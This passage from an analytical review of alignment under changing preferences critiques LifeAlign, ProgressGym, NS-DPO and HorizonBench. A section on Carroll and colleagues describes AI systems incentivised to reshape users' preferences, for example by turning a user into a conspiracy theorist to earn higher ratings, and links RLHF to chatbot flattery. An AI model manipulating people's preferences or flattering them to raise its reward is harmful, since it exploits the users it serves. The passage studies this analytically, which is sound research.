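Li and colleagues call joint training the upper bound, and Zhang and colleagues say the same of retraining on all past data in COPR, because a model trained on every dataset at once has nothing to forget. Yet LifeAlign scored higher than joint training on two of the three measures, with 57.4 against 57.0 on the DeepSeek ratings and 26.4 against 26.3 on ROUGE-L. On BLEU-4, the reported average for joint training is 30.6, but its six task scores average 29.0, which puts LifeAlign slightly ahead on that measure too, at 29.1.

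CPPO also beat retraining in its own study and on COPR's benchmark of 18 subject areas, where it scored 0.890 to retraining's 0.879. The gap on COPR's benchmark is small compared with the reported variation of more than 0.04 in each score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the instability of PPO, which they used for retraining. A weak training run can score lower than the same data would allow.

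Tasks can also interfere with one another during joint training. On the helpful part of HH-RLHF, a model trained on that task alone scored 25.8 on ROUGE-L, and the jointly trained model scored 18.3. Joint training is therefore better described as a strong baseline, even when the tasks do not contradict each other.

When old and new preferences conflict, a joint model that ignores dates has the same weakness as the pooled method in the earlier examples, because old comparisons can outweigh new ones. A model trained only on recent data can then follow current preferences better, so joint training is not an upper bound on how well a model can follow them.

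### A new task or a changed preference

None of these benchmarks deliberately repeats a comparison at a later stage with the preference reversed. The closest case is the move from the harmless to the helpful part of HH-RLHF, since refusing a request may be harmless but unhelpful. However, the two parts use different kinds of prompts. As Zhang and colleagues describe, crowdworkers sought advice or help with tasks for the helpful part and tried to provoke harmful answers for the harmless part. A model can therefore satisfy both datasets by distinguishing between the two kinds of request.

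This is a sensible design for testing retention because the old and new tasks teach different things, so a lower score on an old task reflects a real loss. On Safe-RLHF, for example, the final DeepSeek rating was 64.7 for LifeAlign and 43.1 for training without protection. That difference could matter to a developer who cannot retrain on all past data, whether or not anyone's preferences have changed.

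*Beyond Static Models* calls this problem alignment forgetting and distinguishes it from alignment conflict, in which two norms are incompatible. It finds that the literature often conflates the two and that most methods address only forgetting. The usual scores can be misleading in a conflict. In the two-year example, where raters switch from the detailed to the concise answer, treat each year as a task and compare two models at the end:

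| | Year 1 comparisons | Year 2 comparisons | Average final performance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old preference | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Adopts the new preference | 30% | 70% | 50% | −40 |

The two models have equal averages, and the one that ignored the change scores better on backward transfer. But a developer who wants to satisfy current users would choose the other model.

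Methods designed to score well on these measures may also resist such a change. Once a model has learned the new preference, it might give a stored first-year comparison a probability of 0.1. LifeAlign would then give that outdated record a factor of 0.81, but give a new record that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9 a factor of only 0.01. The weight-editing step could add to this resistance, because undoing an old preference probably requires changes that overlap with the original update, and LifeAlign halves the overlapping part. Li and colleagues did not test a reversal, so the size of either effect is unknown.

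To test whether a model tracks changed preferences, an evaluator would need answers to the same or closely matched comparisons, with the date of each answer. The evaluator would also have to decide which old answers still apply. A drop in performance on those would count as forgetting. Where an old answer no longer applies, the evaluator would score the model only against the new one.

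## ProgressGym and nine centuries of values, 2024

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which each stage is a century, so the order of the stages comes from history. Qiu and colleagues were concerned about value lock-in. Language models learn today's values and pass them on to users, which could entrench today's moral mistakes. Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has worked against such entrenchment in the past. They therefore wanted alignment methods that learn how values change, and a way to test those methods.

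### A model for each century

The texts are 38 gigabytes of books, pamphlets and legal documents from 1221 to 2022, almost all in English. Simple rules removed about 15% of the characters, mostly scanning artifacts and editors' notes. A small language model, Mistral-7B, then corrected scanning errors and translated older English and foreign languages into modern English.

ProgressGym uses language models as proxies for the people of each century, since people from the past can't compare chatbot answers. Qiu and colleagues took Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, and further trained a separate copy on each century's texts. They then taught these proxies to follow instructions, using about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had judged timeless and neutral about values.

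A set of 5,104 questions measures any model's values on 19 dimensions covering basic morality, social morality, values and worldviews. In one question, a student who missed a graded assignment can accept the situation or tell the professor about a family tragedy. The probabilities a model gives to particular answers, averaged over several wordings, produce a profile of 19 numbers.

### Three tasks and their maximum scores

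At each step, the method under test asks the current century's proxy to choose between pairs of answers and trains its own model on the choices. Let c(n, k) be the cosine similarity between that model's profile after step n and the profile of century k's proxy. It is 1 when the two profiles are proportional. The following task adds up the similarities to the current century:

Follow = Σₙ c(n, n).

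The stated maximum is 8, which implies eight scored steps rather than nine.

The prediction task gives more weight to later centuries:

Predict = Σₙ Σₘ max over k ≥ m of c(n, k).

For each starting century m, the formula takes the model's highest similarity to any century from m onwards. If a model's similarities to three successive centuries are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the highest values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 2.5. Reversing the order gives 0.9 three times, or 2.7, because the last century now has the highest similarity and is included for every starting century.

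The stated maximum for this task is 45, but the printed formula gives 64 if n and m both run over eight centuries, or 81 if they both run over nine. A maximum of 45 requires nine steps that each count only the current and later centuries (9 + 8 + … + 1). Eight such steps give a maximum of 36, which fits the published scores better. The best score on the following task is 7.034, or 88% of 8, and the same method's prediction score of 31.683 is 88% of 36 but 70% of 45.

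The third task, interaction, lets the tested model influence a simulated population and applies the prediction formula to the population's profile. Published scores for this task reach 38.959, so the maximum cannot be 36, and 45 is plausible.

### Lifelong and extrapolative methods

Lifelong alignment trains the model on the current century's choices at every step. The iterative version continues from the previous step's model, while the independent version restarts from the initial model. In the prediction task, lifelong alignment is a persistence baseline because it uses the latest preferences as the forecast.

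Extrapolative alignment predicts which answers people in a later century would choose, then trains on those predictions with either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. The label for each pair of answers is +1 if the proxy chooses answer A and −1 if it chooses answer B. The method makes its predictions by extending the series of past labels into the future.

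Qiu and colleagues define an extrapolation of order M by setting the M-th difference between successive labels to zero. Read literally, this makes first-order extrapolation predict no change at all. Their accompanying theorem instead fits a polynomial of degree M, so that first order means a straight line and second order a parabola. On that reading, if *a* is the latest label, *b* the one before and *c* the one before that, the two versions they tested predict:

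- First order, one century ahead: 2a − b
- Second order, two centuries ahead: 6a − 8b + 3c

The sign of the result shows which answer is preferred. The result's absolute value sets how many copies of the comparison go into the training data, up to five.

| Last three labels, oldest first | First order, one century ahead | Second order, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −3 | −11 (five copies) |
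| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −5 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +3 | +17 (five copies) |

In the third row, the proxies switched from B to A and then stayed with A, yet the second-order method predicts a strong return to B because the parabola through the three labels peaks between the last two and then falls. The method also magnifies random errors in the labels. If these errors are independent, the forecast has 109 times the error variance of the latest label alone (6² + 8² + 3²), before the limit of five copies is applied.

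But gradual change can go unnoticed. If support for answer A falls from 90% to 60%, a label that records only the preferred answer stays at +1, and both methods predict no change. Extrapolating the percentages would preserve the trend.

### Results and failed runs

Qiu and colleagues ran the benchmark only on models with 8 billion parameters, to save computing resources.

| Method | DPO, follow | DPO, predict | RLHF, follow | RLHF, predict |
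|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | **7.034** | **31.683** | 3.579 | 23.251 |
| Lifelong, independent | 6.913 | 31.336 | 4.275 | 16.841 |
| First order, iterative | 6.947 | 31.328 | 0.584 | 5.088 |
| First order, independent | 6.784 | 30.997 | 6.238 | 27.156 |
| Second order, iterative | 6.678 | 30.073 | 2.550 | 18.071 |
| Second order, independent | 6.624 | 29.807 | **6.753** | **29.489** |

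With DPO, lifelong alignment did best even on the prediction task. First-order extrapolation came second and second-order extrapolation came last, in both the iterative and the independent versions. With RLHF, the independent second-order method scored highest on both tasks.

The RLHF scores depend heavily on whether training broke the model. Some models lost the ability to follow instructions, and a step without usable answers scored zero. The lowest total on the following task, 0.584, is less than a typical DPO model scored in a single step. Qiu and colleagues attribute the second-order method's lead on this task to its greater stability, so the lead may come from avoiding breakdowns rather than from predicting values well. On the prediction task, even the weakest DPO run scored higher than the best RLHF run.

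In the interaction task, one failed step reduced the whole score to zero. With RLHF, both extrapolative methods failed, and lifelong alignment scored 38.645. With DPO, lifelong alignment scored 36.650, first-order extrapolation 36.538 and second-order extrapolation 38.959. Qiu and colleagues tested only the independent versions, not the iterative ones, partly for lack of funds.

ProgressGym describes its algorithms as initial attempts, and the results don't support a much stronger claim. The scores have no confidence intervals, and the gap between the iterative lifelong and first-order methods on prediction with DPO is only 0.355. The second-order method also looks two centuries ahead while the first-order method looks one, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the curve from the effect of the distance. If the code followed the printed definition and not the theorem, the first-order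 and lifelong methods trained on identical labels, and the gap between their RLHF scores would be due to chance.

Cosine similarity also makes the scores hard to interpret, because the numbers in a value profile are never negative, which keeps similarities high. Two models with profiles of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) lean opposite ways on both dimensions, yet their similarity is 0.92. The published results do not include a score for an untrained model, which would show how much of a score of 88% is due to alignment.

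### Later information in earlier centuries

ProgressGym presents the labels in the right order. At the sixteenth-century step, a method receives choices only from the proxies for that century and earlier ones. But the proxies themselves contain information from later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on medieval text after it had already been trained on modern text. Further training may change how a model answers without removing what it learned before, so the thirteenth-century proxy may still reflect modern text. The tested model has the same problem because it starts by default as a copy of the benchmark's initial model, according to PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, a page of the project's documentation. The prediction formula can reward this pretraining leakage. A model that matched the twenty-first-century proxy from the start would get a perfect score at every step without learning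 anything from the labels.

Mistral-7B may have added modern ideas when it modernised the texts. It was told to stay faithful to the original, but translating a medieval word for duty or honour means choosing among modern words with different moral associations. One sample, from 1491, advises that a dying person needs "a special friend, who will heartily help and pray for him". A modern reader can easily understand this sentence, so the proxy for that century learned from the period's advice but not its language. Qiu and colleagues would need to compare proxies trained on the original and modernised texts to find out whether modernising the texts also changed the values.

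The evidence that the proxies differ in the right way is mixed. Proxies from distant centuries generally had less similar worldviews than those from neighbouring ones, as expected, but all nine were very similar on moral foundations such as care and loyalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but a shared origin in Llama 3 would produce the same pattern. They list weak transfer of historical values into the models as a possible limitation, and later trained a second set of proxies in the hope of capturing those values better.

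The texts seem to reflect historical change. GPT-4 rated a sample for traits such as religion, and a statistical model extended the ratings to the rest. Religion ratings peaked in the sixteenth century, the time of the Reformation, and fell sharply after the seventeenth. But for the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, the model predicted GPT-4's religion ratings less accurately than predicting the same value every time would have. The mix of sources also changes over time, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the apparent change in values may come from changes in what kind of text survives.

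A simpler problem is that the training comparisons and the scoring questions come from the same collection, and the published procedure does not set any questions aside for scoring only. A method can therefore score well by learning the answers to particular questions, even if its model would not apply the same values to new ones.

### Nine steps through one history

Nine centuries give at most eight changes from one century to the next, and these are not independent. The Enlightenment affected several later centuries, so one lucky guess about its direction may improve a method's results at several steps. Adding more questions per century would not increase the number of changes. Qiu and colleagues note that human history provides only a single trajectory, and suggest realistic synthetic data for methods that need more.

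The published totals also don't show when each method did well. Scores for each century and forecast distance would show whether lifelong alignment led throughout or gained its advantage in one unusual period. They would also separate forecasts for the next century from forecasts for five centuries later, which the prediction score adds together.

ProgressGym tracks values century by century, but developers update AI models every few months, and preferences about style or refusals can change within weeks. Even a perfect result on the benchmark would be little evidence of how well a method handles these faster changes. ProgressGym is better suited to testing whether long-run moral change has a pattern that a method can learn, which is the question that motivated it.

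### When the method changes the people

The prediction and following tasks use fixed proxies, so the tested model cannot alter the next century. The interaction task lets the model influence it. At each step, Qiu and colleagues train a simulated population first on answers from the next century's proxy, to represent the course of history, and then on answers from the tested model, to represent the AI's influence.

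PKU-Alignment's *Judge*, another page of the documentation, describes the task as comparing actual and simulated history. There, the simulated population answers the method's questions, so the method learns from people it has already influenced. In the paper's pseudocode, the historical proxy answers them instead, which removes that feedback. The published scores also include no run without an AI, so readers cannot tell whether a method sped up moral change or held it back. Because the score counts similarity to later centuries as progress, an AI would score higher for moving people towards later values even if those values were worse.

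Carroll and colleagues provide a more general way to describe influence. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions, in which an AI observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. In their version, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how the person evaluates each action. Both states can change after every action:

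T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

This is the probability of the new states given the old ones and the action a. Because it depends on a, the AI's choices can change the standard the person uses to judge later choices.

To define influence, they compare a policy π with an inaction policy that always does nothing. The policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of cognitive states:

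P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction),

where H is the number of steps. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect. The definition does not distinguish good influence from bad, so it covers teaching as well as manipulation.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this action at −100 at first, but seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same action at +100 each time it is repeated. An AI that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later ratings then outweigh his initial objection.

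Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. An AI that considers only the next step may choose clickbait, which pleases the user now but erodes trust later, while one that plans further ahead would take the loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence is irreversible, an AI that maximises the ratings people give at the time will have an incentive to influence them if it plans far enough ahead and they give higher ratings on average in the long run once changed.

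Changing whose ratings count does not solve the problem either. Each of the eight options mentioned earlier has its own drawback:

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
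| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, if the AI leaves their course unchanged | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Can reward clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | Those of one chosen cognitive state | Someone must decide which state is right |
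| Unambiguous improvement | Those of every state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the final objective because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. This could help explain why chatbots flatter users. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

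### What recorded preferences cannot show

Assistants can influence people's preferences, which limits what any test on recorded data can establish, even one with perfectly dated labels. In the two-year example, suppose raters switched to the concise answer because the company released a concise assistant after month 12 and users got used to it. If the company had released a detailed assistant instead, the raters would have kept their old preference.

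An evaluator compares the two assistants on the second-year records. The concise one agrees with 70% of the choices and the detailed one with 30%. If the company had released the detailed assistant instead, the percentages would have been reversed. Each assistant scores higher on the data it helped create, but the evaluator only has records of what happened after the concise one was released.

The remedies from forecasting do not help here. Moving the origin forward keeps later information out of the training data, but every record after month 12 still comes from users of the concise assistant. A longer test period may make the result more misleading, because the assistant's influence on users has more time to build up. The 40-point gap correctly describes how well each assistant fits the recorded preferences, but not which one users would have been happier with after a year of use.

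The problem is smaller when the tested method could hardly have affected the people in the data. An unreleased reward model cannot have changed past raters, so a test can fairly measure how well it predicted their preferences. The evaluator goes beyond the data only when she claims that the method would have stayed as accurate after release. That claim assumes preferences would have changed in the same way under the new method as they did under the old one.

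A company could compare the histories directly by randomly assigning users to different assistants and asking every group the same questions over time. If the groups' preferences diverge by more than chance would explain, the assistants influenced them differently. Users who talk to one another can spread the effect between groups, so it may be better to assign whole workplaces or schools. A simulation like ProgressGym's interaction task is cheaper, but its results depend on how strongly the designers let the AI affect the simulated people.

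Even an experiment needs a baseline to show how people would have changed without an assistant. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice. A group without access to an assistant comes close to this baseline, although its members may still read text that others wrote with one.

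## Benchmarks that simulate changing preferences, 2024 to 2026

Simulated data avoid ProgressGym's reliance on a single history. The evaluator decides when and how much preferences change, and so knows the right answer at every date. Son and colleagues relabelled existing datasets so that preferences shifted partway through, then used the relabelled data to test a training method that gives old comparisons less weight. *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates people whose tastes change after events in their lives, and tests whether language models detect the changes.

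### Giving old comparisons less weight

Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) keeps the DPO loss but multiplies each comparison's share of it by a factor that shrinks with age:

L(π) = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x))).

The sum runs over all comparisons. In each one, someone preferred response *a* to response *b* at step t, and T is the present. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest step, T − 1, has full weight. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 14 steps older has about half that weight, and one from the oldest of 100 steps has 0.6%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The discount reduces the influence of outdated comparisons and adds almost no computation.

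Sliding-window DPO (SW-DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains only on a fixed window of the latest w steps. Discounting old comparisons instead of dropping them keeps some of their information, which helps if most preferences stayed the same and hurts if most reversed.

### What the regret bound assumes

Son and colleagues also prove an upper bound on NS-DPO's regret, the gap in expected reward at time T between the best possible policy and the trained one. The proof covers policies that score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features, a much simpler setting than training a whole language model.

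The error in the estimated weights has two parts. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy comparisons, and would exist even if preferences never changed. Tracking error comes from using comparisons that reflect an older reward. A smaller γ reduces tracking error because the method forgets sooner, but it also leaves less data with any real weight. To balance the two, the proof sets

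γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)),

where B_T limits how far the true weights move in total, adding up every step. With n comparisons spread fairly evenly over time, regret is then at most of the order d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, whereas typical bounds for stationary rewards need only four times as much.

In their abstract, Son and colleagues say the exact nature of the drift is unknown. Their proof assumes B_T is known, though not the drift's timing or shape. A developer would have to estimate B_T from past data or guess. The bound shrinks only if total movement grows more slowly than the square root of n. If preferences keep moving at a constant pace, collecting data for longer makes the bound worse.

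This choice of γ also does not depend on when preferences changed. A change 50 steps ago and an equally large one five steps ago give the same B_T and therefore the same γ, although forgetting should be much faster after the recent change.

### Four simulated shifts

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on one artificial problem and three text datasets. Each had 100 time steps of training data and a test at step 101.

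| Data | Training comparisons | Change in preferences | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2,000 | Gradual, steps 34–66 | NS-DPO above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97; DPO worst |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 10,000 | Gradual, middle third | NS-DPO above 60%; DPO about 55% |
| UltraFeedback | 10,000 | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO above 50% throughout; DPO much lower after large, late changes |
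| Helpful–harmless | 15,000 | Sudden or gradual | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points after gradual change |

In the synthetic problem, eight features describe each of 16 possible responses. The true reward used one set of feature weights until time step 33, shifted gradually to a second set by step 67, and then stayed fixed. In each of ten runs, every method trained on 20 comparisons per time step and then predicted 100 comparisons at step 101. SW-DPO with a window of 33 time steps reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but took more training steps.

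GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions about world issues, with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Son and colleagues turned these shares into comparisons. For example, if 60% of a country's respondents chose one answer and 20% chose another, the first wins 60 / (60 + 20) = 75% of the time. They made the labels follow US opinion at the start and German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion at the end, with a mixture of the two countries in between. They included only responses whose shares differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, so the change is larger than in a typical question. Adding the step number to each prompt barely improved on ordinary DPO.

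For UltraFeedback, a set of general requests and responses, one reward model (PairRM) labeled the comparisons before the change and another (ArmoRM) labeled them afterwards. Across experiments, the two models disagreed on 50% to 100% of the training comparisons. When they disagreed on a high share and the change came late, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points. When they disagreed on 70% or less, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. The largest gains therefore come from changes that reverse nearly every preference, which would be extreme for human raters.

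The helpful–harmless experiment used prompts from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, described earlier, and had 2,000 test comparisons. Labels followed a helpfulness score at first and a safety score later. NS-DPO's lead grew as the change moved closer to the test. In the gradual version, the printed formula jumps to the safety score at step 33, drifts back towards helpfulness, and jumps to safety again at step 66. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes a gradual change.

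NS-DPO also matched DPO on UltraFeedback labels that never changed. Son and colleagues conclude that it does no harm when drift is absent or too small to matter. But with γ = 0.95, 100 equally sized time steps carry about as much information as 39 unweighted ones. Losing that information may not matter with 10,000 comparisons, but it could with a few hundred. The test set had 500 comparisons, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the test could have missed a small disadvantage for NS-DPO.

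### Testing after preferences have settled

These experiments avoid the mistake of the shuffled split, because every training comparison comes from an earlier step than the test. In the opinion data, the test prompts also did not appear in training, so a model could not score well by memorizing answers.

However, all four experiments start testing only at step 101, after the change is over. By then, the new preference has been stable for about 33 steps in the synthetic and opinion data, and for 50, 35 or 20 steps in the UltraFeedback data. The results therefore show how well a method does once it has plenty of new data, but not how long it takes to recover or how it compares with other methods in different regimes.

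In the UltraFeedback experiment where preferences change latest, for instance, the labels switch at step 81. Suppose every comparison reverses, each step has equal data, and a model follows whichever preference has more total weight. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 would need 14 steps of new data to switch, a 33-step window would need 17, and DPO would need more than 80. If an evaluator moved the origin back to the end of step 90, NS-DPO would have only 10 steps of new data and would still predict the old preference.

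The language-model experiments also left out sliding windows. They compared NS-DPO with DPO, a similar date-blind method called IPO, and the version with step numbers in the prompt. DPO trained on only the last ten steps would have been a useful persistence baseline. Without it, the results show that giving old data less weight works better than treating all dates alike, but not that it works better than dropping old data.

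In the helpful–harmless experiment, Son and colleagues also set the discount from the date of the change:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − change point).

The setting is about 0.91 when preferences change at step 51 and 0.76 when they change at step 81. At these values, a comparison made at the moment of the change has less than 1% of the weight of the newest comparison. Choosing the setting based on when the change happens is oracle tuning, and DPO can't benefit from it because it has no comparable setting. The table shows the share of total training weight on comparisons made after a sudden change.

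| Change at step | DPO | NS-DPO, γ = 0.95 | NS-DPO, γ set from the change point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% | 99% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% | 99% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% | over 99% |

The opinion and UltraFeedback experiments are fairer in this respect because they used the same value, γ = 0.95, across three countries, three change points and five levels of disagreement. In every row of the table, more than half the weight falls on new comparisons, which may explain why one value could work in all these settings. After a change at step 81, any γ below about 0.97 would give new comparisons more than half the weight.

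Son and colleagues argue that the exact value of γ matters little, citing the wide range of values that worked in the synthetic problem. But the upper end of that range, 0.97, gives a total weight equal to about 33 full steps, almost exactly as long as preferences had been stable. If preferences had settled only ten steps before the test, the highest workable γ would probably have been lower. SW-DPO also did about equally well in the end with windows of 10 and 33 steps, so the experiment gives only limited support to the claim that a discount is easier to set than a window. The evidence that γ matters little is thinner for language models. Son and colleagues note that results under gradual drift in the helpful–harmless data depended on γ, although both versions they tried beat DPO.

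An evaluator could have chosen γ without knowing the change point by tuning it at an earlier cutoff within the training data, such as the end of step 90. If preferences reversed completely at step 81, this tuning would favour values below about 0.93, because higher values would still follow the old preference at step 90.

### Simulated people and outdated answers

While NS-DPO addresses changes in a whole population, HorizonBench tests whether an assistant can follow one person's changing preferences over six months of conversation, without retraining. Software keeps a record of each simulated user's personality, relationships, life events and preferences, and the tested model never sees this record. Preferences are linked, so a health problem that changes what someone eats can also change which restaurants they like.

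At each simulated life event, there is a 15% chance that two to five preferences change together. A language model invents the event and the new preferences, then writes conversations that fit them. The user mentions the event to the assistant without stating the new preferences. A question can cover a preference once the user has gone 30 days without expressing it.

Each question offers five replies, each written to suit a different preference. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. A model that picks this reply may have remembered the old preference and failed to update it, which an ordinary accuracy score would not show.

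In one example, a restaurant owner first asks for support in the form of stories. After she announces a run for city council, her recorded preference changes to step-by-step plans. Later she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate. The reply that fits her old preference tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall. The reply marked correct asks her to picture the Liberty Bell and gives her a short mantra to repeat, but this isn't really a step-by-step plan. In such a case, a model could track the preference correctly and still not choose the reply marked correct.

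Of the benchmark's 4,245 questions about 360 users, 2,484 concern changed preferences. A history averages about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens (short pieces of text), roughly the length of a 400-page book. Li and colleagues tested 25 models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and the average was 26.3%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). They missed 72% of the questions about preferences that had never changed, so most of the difficulty must come from something other than change.

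The models' wrong answers are also weaker evidence of a bias toward outdated preferences than the overall average suggests. When models chose one of the four wrong replies, they picked the outdated one 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% expected by chance. But three language models generated the users, and the rate was 38.2% for users from OpenAI's o3, 25.7% for those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those from Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all the excess came from o3's users, so it may reflect how o3 writes conversations or answers as much as a general weakness of the tested models.

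A smaller experiment gives better evidence about updating. Li and colleagues asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences and gave them different versions of the history.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The relevant conversations had a median length of 5,300 tokens, against 117,000 for the full histories. Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference helped both models. An irrelevant sentence in the same place lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.5 points, which supports the view that the model had failed to infer the change in preference. The irrelevant sentence raised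 Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points, so part of the 11 points it gained from the sentence stating the preference may have had nothing to do with that sentence's content.

In 91 of the 200 questions, the user also expressed the new preference after the event. A persistence rule that took the last expressed preference as current would pick the right one in those 91 cases and the outdated one in the other 109, so it is useful to report the two groups separately. On the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 51.4% when the event was the only clue. They scored 35.2% and 65.9% when the user also expressed the new preference later.

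Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions have defensible answers. For 60 questions, three people read what the user had said about the event and chose the user's new preference from the five possible values. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's answer 86.7% of the time. On another 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each read single replies without any history and named the preference each reply was meant to express. They were right about 82% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 71% of the questions on changed preferences have both a predictable change and a recognisable correct reply. This rough estimate suggests that a model that tracks preferences perfectly might score well below 100%.

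### Thirteen weeks of human ratings

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to compare the simulated rate of change with the rate in real life. Participants completed seven surveys, two weeks apart, and a final one about a week later. Each time, they rated 52 preferences, such as those about food, daily routines, risk and competition, on a seven-point scale. They also forecast their own ratings for every remaining survey.

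At each survey, participants described a new event they expected in the next two weeks and chose six preferences it might affect. They later reported whether the event had happened. The main calculation uses 470 events that were completed or under way and had all six ratings. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. They found that 17.5% of events met this definition, close to the 15% in the simulation.

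The agreement depends on how large a movement counts as a change:

| Minimum change in a rating | Events with two to five changed ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Three points is a sensible threshold for a large change, but the simulated preferences aren't on a seven-point scale, so we can't tell from them whether it is the right match. The 15% figure would have looked much too low with a threshold of two points and much too high with a threshold of four.

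The 17.5% also includes ratings that would have moved in two weeks anyway, as some answers did in the kidney study, so it isn't the share of events that caused a change. A fairer estimate would subtract how often ratings moved by three points when no relevant event took place. The 52 recurring preferences could be used for that comparison, although participants chose the six linked ones because they expected them to be affected.

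Almost all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They are a poor sample of the public but perhaps a reasonable one of the people who produce preference data. More importantly, they rated personal tastes, such as spicy food, rather than the style of reply they wanted from an assistant. The study can therefore help researchers decide how often simulated preferences should change, but it provides little evidence on whether becoming a political candidate makes someone prefer plans to stories.

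### How the filter affects comparisons between models

HorizonBench started with 45,006 candidate questions. To remove those that a model could answer from the wording of the replies or the latest conversation, Li and colleagues showed each question to five language models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. Only 9.4% remained. If the models had guessed at random and independently, about 33% (0.8⁵) would have remained, so the models could often find the correct reply without the full history.

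However, the correct reply in each surviving question is one that five models passed over when they saw only part of the history. Another model that ignores the history and picks the most natural-looking reply will tend to make the same mistakes, and can easily score below 20%. This explains the below-chance scores better than outdated replies do, because GPT-5 scored 15.4% even on unchanged preferences, which have no outdated reply.

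Four of the five filter models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) are also among the 25 tested. The filter removed every question that these four got right without the full history, but left in questions that other models could guess. Suppose two models use the history correctly on 40% of the questions and answer the rest from surface clues. If one of them was in the filter and makes the same choices again, it gets the rest wrong and scores 40%. If the other was not in the filter and guesses a fifth of the rest correctly, it scores 52%. The 12-point gap is due only to which model helped select the questions.

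This bias is clear in direction but not in size. A model from the same family as a filter model may make similar guesses and lose points too. The fifth filter model, Claude Opus 4.6, is closely related to the top-scoring Opus 4.5, so the bias may have reduced Opus 4.5's lead.

Li and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which kept a question if at least three of the five models answered it incorrectly. The strict scores in this table come from the 981 questions that o3 generated, and the looser filter left 3,628.

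| Model | All five wrong | At least three wrong | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.8% | 73.0% | 12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55.1% | 60.3% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.2% | 73.7% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 65.1% | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (in the filter) | 16.2% | 25.0% | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 21.5% | 10.8 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, ranks second under the strict filter and sixth under the looser one, while Claude Opus 4.5 moves from third to first. The looser filter also includes questions whose answers are easier to guess, so neither ranking can be treated as the correct one. Because the rankings depend on the filter, they are a weak basis for choosing a model.

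Comparisons within one model are safer. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences stayed similar under the looser filter, averaging 2.5 points. When Li and colleagues left out the four models that had helped to filter, the gap remained negative for all 21 others. To compare models with one another, an evaluator could filter with models she does not plan to test. Alternatively, she could skip the filter, score every model with and without the history, and report how much the history helped.

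### What simulated changes can establish

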